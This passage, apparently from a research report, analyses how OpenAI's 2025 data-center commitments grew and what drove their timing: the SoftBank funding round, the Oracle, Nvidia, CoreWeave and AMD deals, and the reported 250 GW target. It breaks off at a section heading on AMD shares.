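OpenAI's funding grew much more that spring than its signed purchases did. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced on March 31 that the company was raising $40 billion in a round led by SoftBank. The round valued OpenAI at $300 billion, almost double the $157 billion of the previous October. The surge in users came too late to have prompted the deal, which SoftBank's board approved on March 27, Japan time, two days after the image generator launched.

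SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) set out a condition on the money. SoftBank would provide $10 billion in April, financed largely with bank loans, and up to $30 billion in December. It planned for other investors to supply $10 billion of the total. The December payment would shrink to $10 billion, reducing the round from $40 billion to $20 billion, unless OpenAI completed a recapitalization by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. At the time, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors held rights to a share of its profits rather than ordinary stock. The recapitalization would replace those rights with shares in a new company.

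In the spring, half of the money was still uncertain. OpenAI completed the change in October, and SoftBank made its final payment of $22.5 billion in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025).

About $18 billion of the round was reportedly meant for Stargate, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Secures $40B in Historic Funding Round*. Reports in January had put OpenAI's contribution to the joint company at $15 billion to $19 billion. The round therefore seems to have funded a commitment OpenAI had already made, and the $18 billion would cover less than 4% of Stargate's planned $500 billion.

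SoftBank said its investment was aligned with Stargate. It reasoned that OpenAI needed massive computing power to reach AGI, and that SoftBank would profit as OpenAI grew. The building plan gave OpenAI something to offer investors, which fits the idea that fundraising encouraged large announcements. But the spring round, which raised a record sum for a private technology company, did not lead OpenAI to announce a larger compute goal.

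### Stargate UAE

The other step was a campus in Abu Dhabi, the first foreign project to carry the Stargate name. In May, a week after President Trump visited the United Arab Emirates, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster there, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), the Emirati technology company G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it using Nvidia's chips.

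At $50 billion per gigawatt, the campus would be a much bigger project than both CoreWeave contracts together. But the announcement included no price and no promise by OpenAI to buy a particular amount of capacity, so it is closer to a stated intention than to a purchase. The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's American sites, again without a published sum. (OpenAI mentioned a separate Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. That number has nothing to do with the total Altman gave in November.)

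Diplomacy explains the date of the agreement better than demand does. The US and Emirati governments had announced an AI partnership during Trump's visit. OpenAI had developed its agreement in close coordination with the US government and thanked Trump for "making it possible". It also wanted the agreement to be the first of ten partnerships with foreign governments.

### Why the contracts stayed small

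Altman wanted capacity at once in April, and a contract for new data centers would have delivered nothing for many months. OpenAI could fill the gap only by rationing and by renting existing chips from a company such as CoreWeave. The surge could have persuaded OpenAI's leaders to plan for more demand in later years, but they could prepare for many more users without raising the total, because they had signed contracts for only a small part of the $500 billion of data centers already planned. The unchanged total is therefore weak evidence that they had learned nothing from the surge or from R1.

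Money was probably a constraint too. Together, the two CoreWeave contracts were worth less than the $20 billion that OpenAI could count on from the SoftBank round even if its restructuring failed. For a contract worth hundreds of billions, OpenAI would have needed a supplier willing to build before OpenAI had the revenue to pay for it.

One such supplier, Oracle, was already negotiating. On March 10, the same day as the CoreWeave announcement, Oracle (2025) told investors it looked forward to "signing our first Stargate contract". Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said on the earnings call that he expected a large contract "fairly soon", Data Center Dynamics reported. On the next earnings call, in June, chief executive Safra Catz said the Stargate partnership was still in the works, according to Asianet Newsable.

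This weakens the comparison, because the spring looks quiet only if one counts just signed contracts. But it does not make the image surge a better explanation for what came later. Oracle was expecting a large contract two weeks before the image generator launched, so the surge cannot have started those talks. R1 had been public for seven weeks by then and had not stopped them. The surge may still have made the eventual contract bigger, but checking this would require comparing the terms under discussion in early March with those in May, and neither company has published them.

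## June to September 2025: the Oracle contract

In the middle of 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle, nearly 19 times the value of its two CoreWeave contracts combined. The deal became public in pieces over almost three months. Oracle disclosed the contract before OpenAI's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July and the release of its GPT-5 model in August, so neither event could have caused it.

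### How the deal became public

On Oracle's June 11 earnings call, Catz said the company's business with OpenAI was "still small numbers" compared with everything else it was doing, according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it had not yet earned, was $138 billion at the end of May, and Catz expected it to more than double within a year. Ellison added that this forecast would be too low if Stargate turned out as advertised.

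On June 30, Oracle disclosed in a securities filing that it had signed several large cloud contracts, including one "expected to contribute more than $30 billion in annual revenue starting in FY28" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Oracle did not name the customer or give the capacity. Catz presented the contracts as a strong start to the new fiscal year. The previous one had ended on May 31, according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*, so Oracle seems to have signed in June, probably after the call on June 11, although Catz may just have been discreet about a deal that was nearly done. Fiscal 2028 runs from June 2027 to May 2028, so the large payments were due to begin about two years after signing.

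Bloomberg identified the customer as OpenAI later that week. Its story, which the South China Morning Post carried as *OpenAI to rent more computing power from Oracle data centres*, cited people familiar with the work who said OpenAI would rent about 4.5 GW of additional capacity in the United States. One of them said this agreement made up at least part of the contract in Oracle's filing.

On July 22, OpenAI confirmed the capacity in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) but gave no price or start date. Together with the Abilene site, the deal would give OpenAI more than 5 GW under development, enough to run over two million chips. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that OpenAI would pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year, according to a summary by TipRanks.

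The contract's full price became public in September. On September 9, Oracle (2025) reported that its backlog had grown by $317 billion in one quarter, to $455 billion. The next day, the Wall Street Journal's *Oracle, OpenAI Sign $300 Billion Cloud Deal* cited people familiar with the matter, who said that most of the increase came from OpenAI, which would buy $300 billion of computing over about five years, starting in 2027. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed the agreement that day, but National Technology News' *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300bn cloud deal as scale and risk climb* reported that neither company had publicly confirmed it. On September 23, OpenAI (2025) publicly confirmed that the partnership was worth more than $300 billion. By then it was describing the capacity as "up to" 4.5 GW.

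### $30 billion or $60 billion a year

The $300 billion contract averages $60 billion a year over five years, twice the $30 billion a year in Oracle's June filing. Either the deal grew substantially over the summer, or $30 billion was only the starting rate. If the deal grew, an event in July or August might have prompted OpenAI to enlarge a contract it had already signed.

A low starting rate is the more likely explanation. SiliconANGLE wrote that the payments would rise each year as more data centers opened. If OpenAI paid $30 billion in the first year, the next four years would have to average $67.5 billion to reach $300 billion. The capacity also stayed the same. Bloomberg's sources put it at 4.5 GW at the start of July, and the Journal gave the same figure in September.

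The price per gigawatt also supports this reading. If $30 billion a year paid for all 4.5 GW, Oracle would receive about $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so Oracle would probably have lost money. At $60 billion a year, Oracle would receive $13.3 billion per gigawatt, which leaves room for interest and profit.

OpenAI tied the $300 billion to the agreement it announced in July. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* later treated it as a separate promise, made a few months after the first agreement. The companies may have changed the price or length of the contract over the summer, but they do not seem to have added capacity.

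### What OpenAI could afford

OpenAI disclosed in June that it was bringing in about $10 billion a year, so the average annual Oracle bill would be six times its revenue at signing. Revenue would have to grow by a factor of about 2.4 each year to equal that bill by mid-2027. OpenAI was growing faster than that in 2025, but if it spent all its revenue on Oracle, it would have nothing left for Microsoft, CoreWeave or its own staff. A first-year bill of $30 billion would be easier to meet, since revenue would only have to triple to cover it.

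OpenAI did not expect to be profitable when the payments began. Altman had reportedly told investors in 2024 that a profit was unlikely before 2029, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI would therefore have to pay Oracle for at least a year and a half while losing money, and investors would have to cover part of the cost. OpenAI's revenue in June 2025 was too small to explain a contract of this size, but its forecasts could explain it if its leaders believed them and could persuade investors to do the same.

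Oracle took on much of the risk because it has to install chips in data centers before OpenAI pays to use them. SiliconANGLE, citing the Journal, put Oracle's debt at 427% of its equity, compared with 32% for Microsoft, and expected Oracle to borrow more to buy the chips. *Why OpenAI's $300 billion deal with Oracle has set the 'AI bubble'* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune, described how the deal lifted Oracle's shares and revived fears of an AI bubble. But Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that Oracle could sell the capacity to other customers if OpenAI didn't grow enough to use it.

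The contract looks more binding than most of OpenAI's other promises that year. On the June call, Catz described the contracts in Oracle's backlog as non-cancelable, and OpenAI's appears to have made up most of the backlog by September. If her description applies to it, OpenAI cannot withdraw as it could from a letter of intent. But the companies have not published the terms, and a non-cancelable contract would not help Oracle much if OpenAI ran out of money. The deal is therefore good evidence that Oracle believed in OpenAI's growth, but weaker evidence of OpenAI's own confidence, since Oracle and its lenders would share the losses.

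### The Olympiad result and GPT-5

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. It scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model rather than a system built for mathematics. The result was therefore evidence that using more computation when answering could help with long, difficult arguments as well as short questions.

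The exam result came too late to trigger the Oracle contract. Oracle disclosed the deal on June 30, and Bloomberg published its size in gigawatts within days. The contestants did not sit the exam until mid-July, so even OpenAI's researchers could not have known the result when the company signed. GPT-5, released in August, and Meta's July announcement of its spending plans also came too late.

Earlier results inside OpenAI are harder to rule out. Its leaders had seen GPT-5 well before the public did. On July 21, Altman wrote to employees that one copy of GPT-5 running around the clock would be powerful, "but personally I think 100 instances sounds better", according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). He added that OpenAI had to "get more ambitious about compute" to bring a lot of AI to a lot of people. This suggests he expected better models to increase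 compute use, and he may well have thought so in June. But he wrote the memo three weeks after Oracle's filing, when the company had good reason to present the deal as farsighted. None of the press accounts of the negotiations mentions a particular research result.

OpenAI's earlier plans are also enough to explain why it wanted 4.5 GW. The company had described data centers on this scale to the Biden administration in September 2024, and the new capacity was less than half of the 10 GW in the Stargate plan. An internal breakthrough in the spring could have made OpenAI more eager to sign, but the contract is no larger than one would expect without it.

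A shortage of computing power is a more obvious motive, though the shortage was not new in June. The Journal reported that OpenAI hoped the deal would address shortages that had slowed its work on new models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*. The contract begins in 2027, so it could do little about a shortage in 2025, but OpenAI may have learned from the shortage to order early. For the near term, Altman was counting on other capacity, and told employees to expect the equivalent of two million Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, by the end of August and about twice that by the end of the year.

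Competition for Oracle's data centers may have added some urgency, since OpenAI risked a longer wait if it delayed. Catz said on the June call that Oracle was turning customers away or scheduling them for later because it could not build fast enough. Ellison said an unnamed customer had recently ordered all the capacity Oracle had, wherever it was. However, both executives were promoting Oracle to investors, and they described demand from many kinds of customers, not just AI companies.

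### The slow start of the joint company

The slow start of the joint company that OpenAI and SoftBank had announced in January helps explain the date of the contract. Brown and Jin (2025), in *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the company had not completed a deal for a single data center by July. The partners had promised to invest $100 billion immediately, but they were now aiming to build one small data center by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. People familiar with the matter said that SoftBank and OpenAI disagreed about important terms, including where to build, and that Altman had gone ahead with other operators in the meantime.

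The two companies disputed that the project was failing. In a joint statement, they said they were advancing projects in several states and "moving at hyperscale". At a SoftBank event the week before, Altman had called their relationship a "wonderful partnership" and said their initial goal was to build 10 GW together. But neither company named a data center deal that the joint venture had completed.

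According to a later report by The Information, summarized in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers, so it took control*, OpenAI employees scouting for sites in those months wanted campuses of 800 MW to 1.2 GW, with much of the power available in 2026 and 2027. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centers and lease them to OpenAI. OpenAI calculated that it would pay a large premium to borrow on its own. Lenders offered much better terms if a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease.

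OpenAI had wanted to build and own its data centers, partly because renting can cost more in the long run. It rented through Oracle instead because Oracle could borrow more cheaply and had a cloud business to run the sites. The companies reportedly agreed to share any savings and the cost of delays and overruns, so OpenAI still carried some of an owner's risk even though it would not own the sites.

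The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* says OpenAI returned to Oracle and SoftBank only after lenders had turned it down. That sequence is hard to square with Ellison's expectation in March that a large Stargate contract would come soon. OpenAI was probably pursuing both loans and an Oracle deal in the spring, and chose Oracle because of its trouble with lenders. If so, the need for financing is the best-supported explanation for that choice, although the account relies on unnamed sources and does not date the lenders' refusals.

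### A replacement more than an addition

Fortune (2025) reported that in March Ellison had talked about a contract with Stargate, which he called the "biggest AI training project out there". In June, Catz still distinguished OpenAI, which was already a customer, from Stargate, which was not yet one. The contract that Oracle disclosed at the end of the month turned out to be with OpenAI directly. SoftBank was not financing any of the new capacity and had run into difficulties in its own financing talks, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in ETCentric's *OpenAI and Oracle Confirm $30B Annual Data Center Contract*. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI also paused its plans for a 1 GW site in Texas while it negotiated with Oracle. This suggests that the Oracle deal took over most of what the joint company was supposed to do.

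Oracle only partly replaced SoftBank, which had taken financial responsibility for the whole project in January. In September, SoftBank and OpenAI announced two sites that could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, a third of the Oracle capacity.

The bad press may also have influenced when OpenAI announced the deal. The Journal published its story about the joint company on Monday, July 21. Altman sent his memo to employees the same day, and OpenAI published the 4.5 GW figure on Tuesday, three weeks after Bloomberg reported it. OpenAI may have wanted to show that Stargate was making progress, though it could equally have planned the date in advance.

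### How much of the $300 billion was new

The Oracle contract added no capacity beyond the January plan, since OpenAI counted all 4.5 GW toward its 10 GW goal, both in July and in September. Altman told employees that "with this deal" OpenAI expected to exceed the $500 billion. He must have been counting on further agreements, because Abilene and the new Oracle sites came to only a little over half of the 10 GW. He mentioned talks with Oracle, SoftBank, Microsoft and others. In September, after adding the SoftBank sites and the CoreWeave projects, OpenAI still put the total at just over $400 billion.

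The dollar figures are harder to compare because the $500 billion was for building data centers, whereas the $300 billion is what OpenAI would pay to use them, including electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit. At $50 billion per gigawatt, building 4.5 GW would cost about $225 billion, which is the part of the contract comparable to the original plan. On that estimate, the other $75 billion would cover expenses the plan never included, without adding capacity.

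The two commitments also cover different periods. The four-year pledge made in January would end in January 2029. If the Oracle contract begins in mid-2027, OpenAI would have paid about $100 billion by then at an even rate, and less if payments start low. Most of the $300 billion would fall due after the original pledge ends.

OpenAI's headline total was still $500 billion in September, but its known signed contracts from 2025 had grown from about $16 billion to about $316 billion. In January, it had planned to put less than $20 billion into a joint company and have SoftBank raise most of the money. By September, it had promised to pay Oracle an average of $60 billion a year out of revenue it did not yet have.

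## September 2025: the Nvidia letter of intent and five new sites

Between September 22 and 25, 2025, OpenAI announced a plan with Nvidia for at least 10 GW of data centers, five new Stargate sites and a bigger contract with CoreWeave. In the same week, Altman told employees that he wanted 250 GW by 2033. Journalists put the announced plans at $850 billion, but the only new purchase contract among them was CoreWeave's, worth up to $6.5 billion.

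### The letter of intent

OpenAI and Nvidia announced their letter of intent on September 22. Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The companies gave no dates for the other nine gigawatts and named no sites. They expected to finalize the details "in the coming weeks", but Fortune (2026) reported that Huang later said Nvidia would not invest the full $100 billion.

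Altman and Huang negotiated the deal largely by themselves, without bankers, according to Newsio's *Altman, Huang and the last-minute negotiations* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report. They met in London, San Francisco and Washington, and both joined President Trump's state visit to Britain the week before the announcement. They finished hours before Altman flew to Texas to present the new Stargate sites. That deadline may explain why they announced a letter of intent before they had a contract. OpenAI told Microsoft about the deal one day in advance.

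### How money would pass between the companies

OpenAI and Nvidia would first sign a definitive agreement for OpenAI to buy Nvidia systems. Nvidia would then invest $10 billion and receive non-voting shares, according to a person close to OpenAI cited in RTÉ's *Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI*. The first payment would therefore arrive well before the first gigawatt was deployed, although the public statement tied the investment to deployment.

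Newsio reports that Nvidia would invest the first $10 billion at a $500 billion valuation, which would give it about 2% of OpenAI. Nine more payments of $10 billion would follow as new capacity came online, each at OpenAI's valuation at the time. The faster that valuation rose, the less of the company OpenAI would give up. At $1 trillion, for example, $10 billion would buy only about 1%.

OpenAI would spend most of the cash on Nvidia's chips. RTÉ's source said OpenAI would buy them, while CNBC reported that it would lease them. Under a lease, OpenAI would pay over several years instead of upfront, and Nvidia would bear the loss when better chips came out. Siegler thought Nvidia was better placed to find another use for the old ones. He added that Nvidia could borrow against the lease contracts to pay for the servers around its chips. Leasing would therefore move much of the borrowing from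 OpenAI, which lenders did not trust with such sums, to Nvidia, one of the richest companies in the world.

Nvidia's investment would still cover only a small part of the cost of each gigawatt. Huang had put that cost at $50 billion to $60 billion, with about $35 billion going to Nvidia. NewStreet Research, cited by Fortune (2025), likewise estimated that every $10 billion Nvidia invested would bring it $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. For each gigawatt, Nvidia would therefore get back the $10 billion it invested, plus $25 billion from other sources. OpenAI and its partners would need a further $15 billion to $25 billion for the building, power equipment and other costs. Across all 10 GW, they would need $400 billion to $500 billion beyond Nvidia's investment.

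OpenAI planned to borrow much of this. Its executives considered selling shares the most expensive way to pay for data centers, but the company had neither positive cash flow nor an investment-grade credit rating. Nvidia's long-term commitment could help it get better terms from banks, according to Newsio's *Nvidia's investment in OpenAI will be in cash* (2025). When asked in October how OpenAI would pay for its side of the deal, Huang said, "They don't have the money yet," and that he expected it to come from revenue, new shares or debt, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Invests in xAI and Is Surprised by AMD/OpenAI Pact*.

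### The charge of circularity

Critics called the arrangement circular because Nvidia would pay a customer that would in turn pay Nvidia. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told RTÉ that the deal would help OpenAI reach "very aspirational goals" but would also fuel concerns that people had raised about earlier deals. Outsiders could mistake Nvidia's own cash for independent demand for its chips. The deal would also concentrate Nvidia's risks. If OpenAI got into trouble, Nvidia would lose a large customer and much of the value of its OpenAI shares at the same time. Under a lease, it might also get many chips back when few others wanted them.

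OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, replied that Nvidia was supplying some equity to get the project started but would "get paid for all those chips as those chips get deployed", according to Crypto News Navigator's *OpenAI's $100 billion deal with Nvidia*. She summed up the case for the deals as "More compute, more revenue" in a CNBC segment reposted as Reportify's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* (2025). Nvidia told Zuhair that it does not require companies it invests in to use its technology, according to *NVIDIA’s CEO Jensen Huang ‘Scrambled’ To Rescue a Stalled Deal From Collapse*.

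Nvidia's reply is hard to reconcile with the letter of intent, which linked its payments to the deployment of Nvidia systems. OpenAI remained free to use other suppliers' chips and kept working on one of its own, but deploying a gigawatt of those would not have brought in another $10 billion from Nvidia. Friar's reply is stronger, because on NewStreet's numbers Nvidia would be funding about 29% of what it sold to OpenAI. Most of the money would have to come from sources other than Nvidia, though OpenAI had not yet raised it.

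Investors liked the deal at first. Nvidia's market value rose by about $170 billion after the announcement, much more than it proposed to invest over the whole project.

### Five sites and the claim to be ahead of schedule

In Abilene on September 23, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the five sites. Oracle would develop three of them, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location later revealed to be in Wisconsin. SoftBank and OpenAI would develop the other two, in Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank had already broken ground, and in Milam County, Texas, where its subsidiary SB Energy would supply the power infrastructure.

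OpenAI (2025) said that these sites, the existing Abilene campus and its projects with CoreWeave totaled nearly 7 GW and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. It said this put it on a "clear path" to securing the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, ahead of schedule.

OpenAI's claim to be ahead of schedule depends on the word "securing". The January pledge was to invest the money, but in September OpenAI was counting sites and agreements, and most of the sites had no working data center. Abilene was the exception. Oracle had begun delivering chips there in June, and OpenAI was already using them to train and run models. OpenAI could reasonably say it had found sites sooner than expected, but this did not mean the investment was ahead of schedule.

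Much of the 7 GW had also been announced already. The three Oracle sites were locations for the 4.5 GW in the Oracle agreement, which OpenAI had announced in July. The clearest additions were the two SoftBank sites and a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene.

OpenAI's figures are also hard to reconcile. It said the three Oracle sites and the Abilene expansion could deliver over 5.5 GW. SoftBank's 1.5 GW brings that to over 7 GW without the original Abilene campus or CoreWeave, but the total of "nearly 7" was supposed to include both. OpenAI may have included the original campus in the 5.5 GW, or it may have used maximum capacities for individual sites and a more cautious figure for the total.

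The original $500 billion budget was probably too small for 10 GW. More than $400 billion for nearly 7 GW works out to over $57 billion per gigawatt, within Huang's range. At that price, 10 GW would cost more than $570 billion. Less than $100 billion of the budget remained for the last 3 GW, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. The likely overrun fits Altman's prediction to employees in July that the company would exceed $500 billion.

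### CoreWeave and the 17 GW count

On September 25, CoreWeave (2025) announced that OpenAI had expanded its agreement by up to $6.5 billion, to about $22.4 billion in total. The new capacity was for training OpenAI's next models. It was larger than the May expansion but small next to the other announcements, at less than 1% of the $850 billion.

That sum appears in *Sam Altman's AI empire will devour as much power as New York* (Roytburg, 2025), alongside a total of 17 GW. It seems to come from adding Nvidia's 10 GW to the nearly 7 GW of Stargate sites and multiplying by $50 billion per gigawatt. This assumes the two do not overlap, but the Stargate sites were also going to use Nvidia chips, and the Stargate name now covered the Nvidia deal too.

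OpenAI probably treated the Nvidia plan as additional to Stargate. One day after announcing 10 GW with Nvidia, it said it was still about 3 GW short of its 10 GW Stargate goal, which it would already have reached if it had counted the Nvidia plan. A person familiar with the deal also told RTÉ that it did not change OpenAI's existing plans. But the companies had not named sites for the Nvidia plan, so outsiders could not check whether some of its 10 GW would go into buildings that OpenAI had already announced.

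Altman acknowledged people's worries about such a large total, saying "I totally get that," according to Torre News' *Sam Altman on worries about OpenAI's $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025).

### The note to staff

Altman set a far larger goal in a note to employees that week. According to Alex Heath's newsletter, Sources, he wrote that OpenAI had formed an "industrial compute" team and aimed to have 250 GW by 2033. The Information also reported on the note. CoreWeave's announcement supports the claim about the team, because it quotes Peter Hoeschele as OpenAI's vice president of infrastructure and industrial compute.

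In The Information's *Sam Altman Wants 250 Gigawatts of Power. Is That Possible?*, Gardizy (2025) calculated that 250 GW would cost $12.5 trillion at $50 billion per gigawatt, and called the figure aspirational. That much power is about a third of peak US electricity demand. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) argued that building enough gas-fired and similar plants to supply it in under a decade was infeasible.

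The two reports disagree about when OpenAI had 230 MW of capacity. Heath dated it to the start of 2025 and put capacity at more than 2 GW by the end of that year. Gardizy dated it to the start of 2024, and a person with knowledge of the plan told her to expect about 2.4 GW of Nvidia-powered capacity by the end of 2025. OpenAI's later disclosures support Gardizy's date, putting capacity at 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 0.6 GW at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI's capacity therefore roughly tripled in 2025, whereas Heath's dates would imply almost a tenfold increase.

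Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI gave investors a figure of 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. That is below both forecasts, but OpenAI did not necessarily miss its plan, because the figures may measure different things. Computing equipment that draws 1.9 GW would need roughly 2.5 GW of total site power, and it is not clear which of these OpenAI's figure or the forecasts measured.

To get from 1.9 GW to 250 GW in eight years, OpenAI would have to grow by about 84% a year. It tripled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025, so the target may have looked less extravagant inside the company than outside. But the same growth rate requires more construction each year as the total rises, and OpenAI would have to add more than 110 GW in the final year alone. China, which builds more new power capacity than any other country, added 429 GW for its entire economy in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Electrons Are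 Destiny* (2025).

Altman publicly expressed a similar ambition on September 23 in *Abundant Intelligence*, where he wrote that he wanted a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, it would produce 250 GW in just under five years.

### GPT-5 and Altman's August remarks

OpenAI had released GPT-5, its new main model, in early August. Many users disliked it because it seemed colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back within days. Altman admitted to reporters at a dinner that the company had "totally screwed up some things on the rollout" (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

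These complaints were mostly about GPT-5's personality, so they are weak evidence of whether more compute still produced better models. Gardizy made a more relevant observation, that the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If OpenAI had based its plans on the model it had just released, the smaller improvement would have been a reason to slow down.

OpenAI's confidence in September could have come partly from its unreleased models and the gains it expected from future ones. "We have better models, and we just can't offer them," Altman said at the dinner, blaming a lack of capacity. One of these may have been the experimental model that had performed so well at the Mathematical Olympiad in July. People working for Altman and for his rivals also told Gardizy that their bosses expected significant gains from training on Nvidia's newest chips. Outsiders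 can't check the unreleased models or these forecasts.

At the same dinner, Altman predicted that OpenAI would before long spend "trillions of dollars" building data centers. He also said investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Both can be true, because a technology can be very valuable even if investors overpay for companies that work on it. In Abilene he again predicted "booms and busts", Goldman reported, but said he was confident about growth over the period OpenAI had to plan for.

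Someone who thinks investors are overexcited has a reason to raise money before their mood changes, though Altman did not say this was his reason. The Nvidia plan would have only partly done this, because nine of the ten payments would come later, when investors might be less enthusiastic.

### Whether ambition jumped in September

Altman's August remark makes it doubtful that OpenAI's ambition grew suddenly in the following weeks. At $50 billion per gigawatt, even $2 trillion would buy 40 GW, more than twice the 17 GW that alarmed people in September. The idea of building on such a scale was older still. In September 2024, according to Fortune (2024), the head of the power company Constellation Energy had heard that Altman wanted five to seven 5 GW data centers, which would total 25 to 35 GW. Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, told Roytburg that OpenAI had gone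 from talking about 5 GW to 10 and then 17 in a year and a half, but 5 GW was the size of just one of those proposed data centers.

In September 2025, OpenAI gained a partner in Nvidia, which was willing to publicly back another 10 GW of computing capacity and possibly invest $100 billion. The origins of that deal therefore matter more than anything in August.

Nvidia first proposed a large project soon after the Stargate launch in January. Huang wanted to be the one announcing such a deal with Altman, according to people familiar with his thinking cited in *How Altman Tied Tech's Biggest Players to OpenAI* (Jin, 2025). The talks stalled. On June 27, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun renting Google's AI chips to run ChatGPT. Huang called Altman to ask whether it was true and signaled that he was ready to resume negotiations, according to Telecomlive's *‘Google news’ that reportedly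 made Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang call OpenAI*, citing the Wall Street Journal. A person who spoke to Huang told the Journal that Huang realized Nvidia could help OpenAI by investing in it directly (quoted in Zuhair).

On this account, GPT-5 and the August dinner both came too late to have restarted the talks, although either could have affected the final terms. Competition played a part, but mainly between Nvidia and Google to supply OpenAI. Nvidia had a strong reason to offer OpenAI generous terms because OpenAI was trying out Google's chips.

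OpenAI's need for more capacity could explain why it wanted a deal of this size. ChatGPT's message volume was doubling every eight months, according to OpenAI's September policy paper. If that pace continued for two years, and each message took the same amount of computing, OpenAI would need eight times its 2025 capacity, or about 15 GW. Cheaper answers would lower the figure, while reasoning models and more training would raise it. (Altman gave a faster rate in Abilene, saying that use had grown tenfold in 18 months. Doubling every eight months gives only about a fivefold increase, so he may have been measuring something other than messages.)

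The capacity shortage explains why OpenAI would accept another 10 GW, but not why the offer came when it did. Demand had been growing all year, and users were short of capacity in March as well as in August. In the spring, OpenAI responded by rationing its services and signing a $4 billion contract. By September it had more capacity on order than in the spring, with contracts for around 8 GW by 2028 even before the Nvidia announcement, Gardizy reported. The deal also couldn't help users soon, because the first chips were a year away.

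Nvidia's money fits the timing better. Nvidia's first approach, early in the year, led to no agreement, even though OpenAI already wanted far more compute. According to the Journal, Huang's idea of a direct investment came after the June report, and the companies announced a plan less than three months later. The size also fits, since Nvidia would make ten payments for 10 GW. Nvidia would cover at most a fifth of the cost, but its support could make the rest easier to borrow. OpenAI also sought financing help elsewhere. In its September paper, it asked the US government to expand loan guarantees so that AI companies could buy American-made chips. Its infrastructure team was in Tokyo discussing financing with SoftBank's Son while Altman negotiated with Huang.

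The main weaknesses of this explanation are that it rests largely on anonymous sources and that no published account shows when the companies settled on 10 GW. If OpenAI had already asked for that amount in the spring, Nvidia's investment would explain why the deal went ahead but not its size.

Nvidia's investment cannot explain the 250 GW target, since $100 billion is less than 1% of $12.5 trillion. In the note, Altman wrote, "We are in a compute competition against better-resourced companies," and added that OpenAI had to maintain its lead. Gardizy took him to mean Google and Meta, and data center developers told her that most of OpenAI's top competitors were asking for single campuses of 8 to 10 GW. That pressure had been building for months. Announcing the target to its own staff also didn't commit OpenAI to any spending, so the target is much weaker evidence of what Altman believed than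 even a small contract would be.

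## October 2025: the AMD and Broadcom chip agreements

In the first two weeks of October, OpenAI announced plans for another 16 GW of chips. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI processors, would supply 6 GW, and Broadcom, which helps other companies develop their own chips, would supply 10 GW. The companies disclosed a binding purchase for only 1 GW of the 16 GW. OpenAI also reached preliminary agreements with two South Korean memory makers.

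### The AMD agreement

OpenAI and AMD signed their agreement on October 5 and announced it the next day. OpenAI (2025) said in the joint statement that it would deploy 6 GW of AMD's processors across several chip generations, beginning with 1 GW of the forthcoming MI450 in the second half of 2026. AMD expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue", but the companies published no price.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, sets out the terms. OpenAI earns the right in stages, the first after AMD delivers the initial gigawatt. To earn the last, OpenAI must have bought all 6 GW and AMD's share price must have reached $600, almost three times its level on the day of the announcement. Further technical and commercial conditions apply,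 and AMD blacked out the detailed schedule. The warrant expires in October 2030.

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that partnerships like the one with OpenAI usually start small and grow, but that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, insisted on a big one from the start (Goldman, 2025, *Meet the power broker of the AI age*). The announcement reflected Brockman's ambition, but according to the filing, OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt. That commitment was still firmer than the Nvidia plan, which remained unsigned in December.

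### How the shares could help pay for chips

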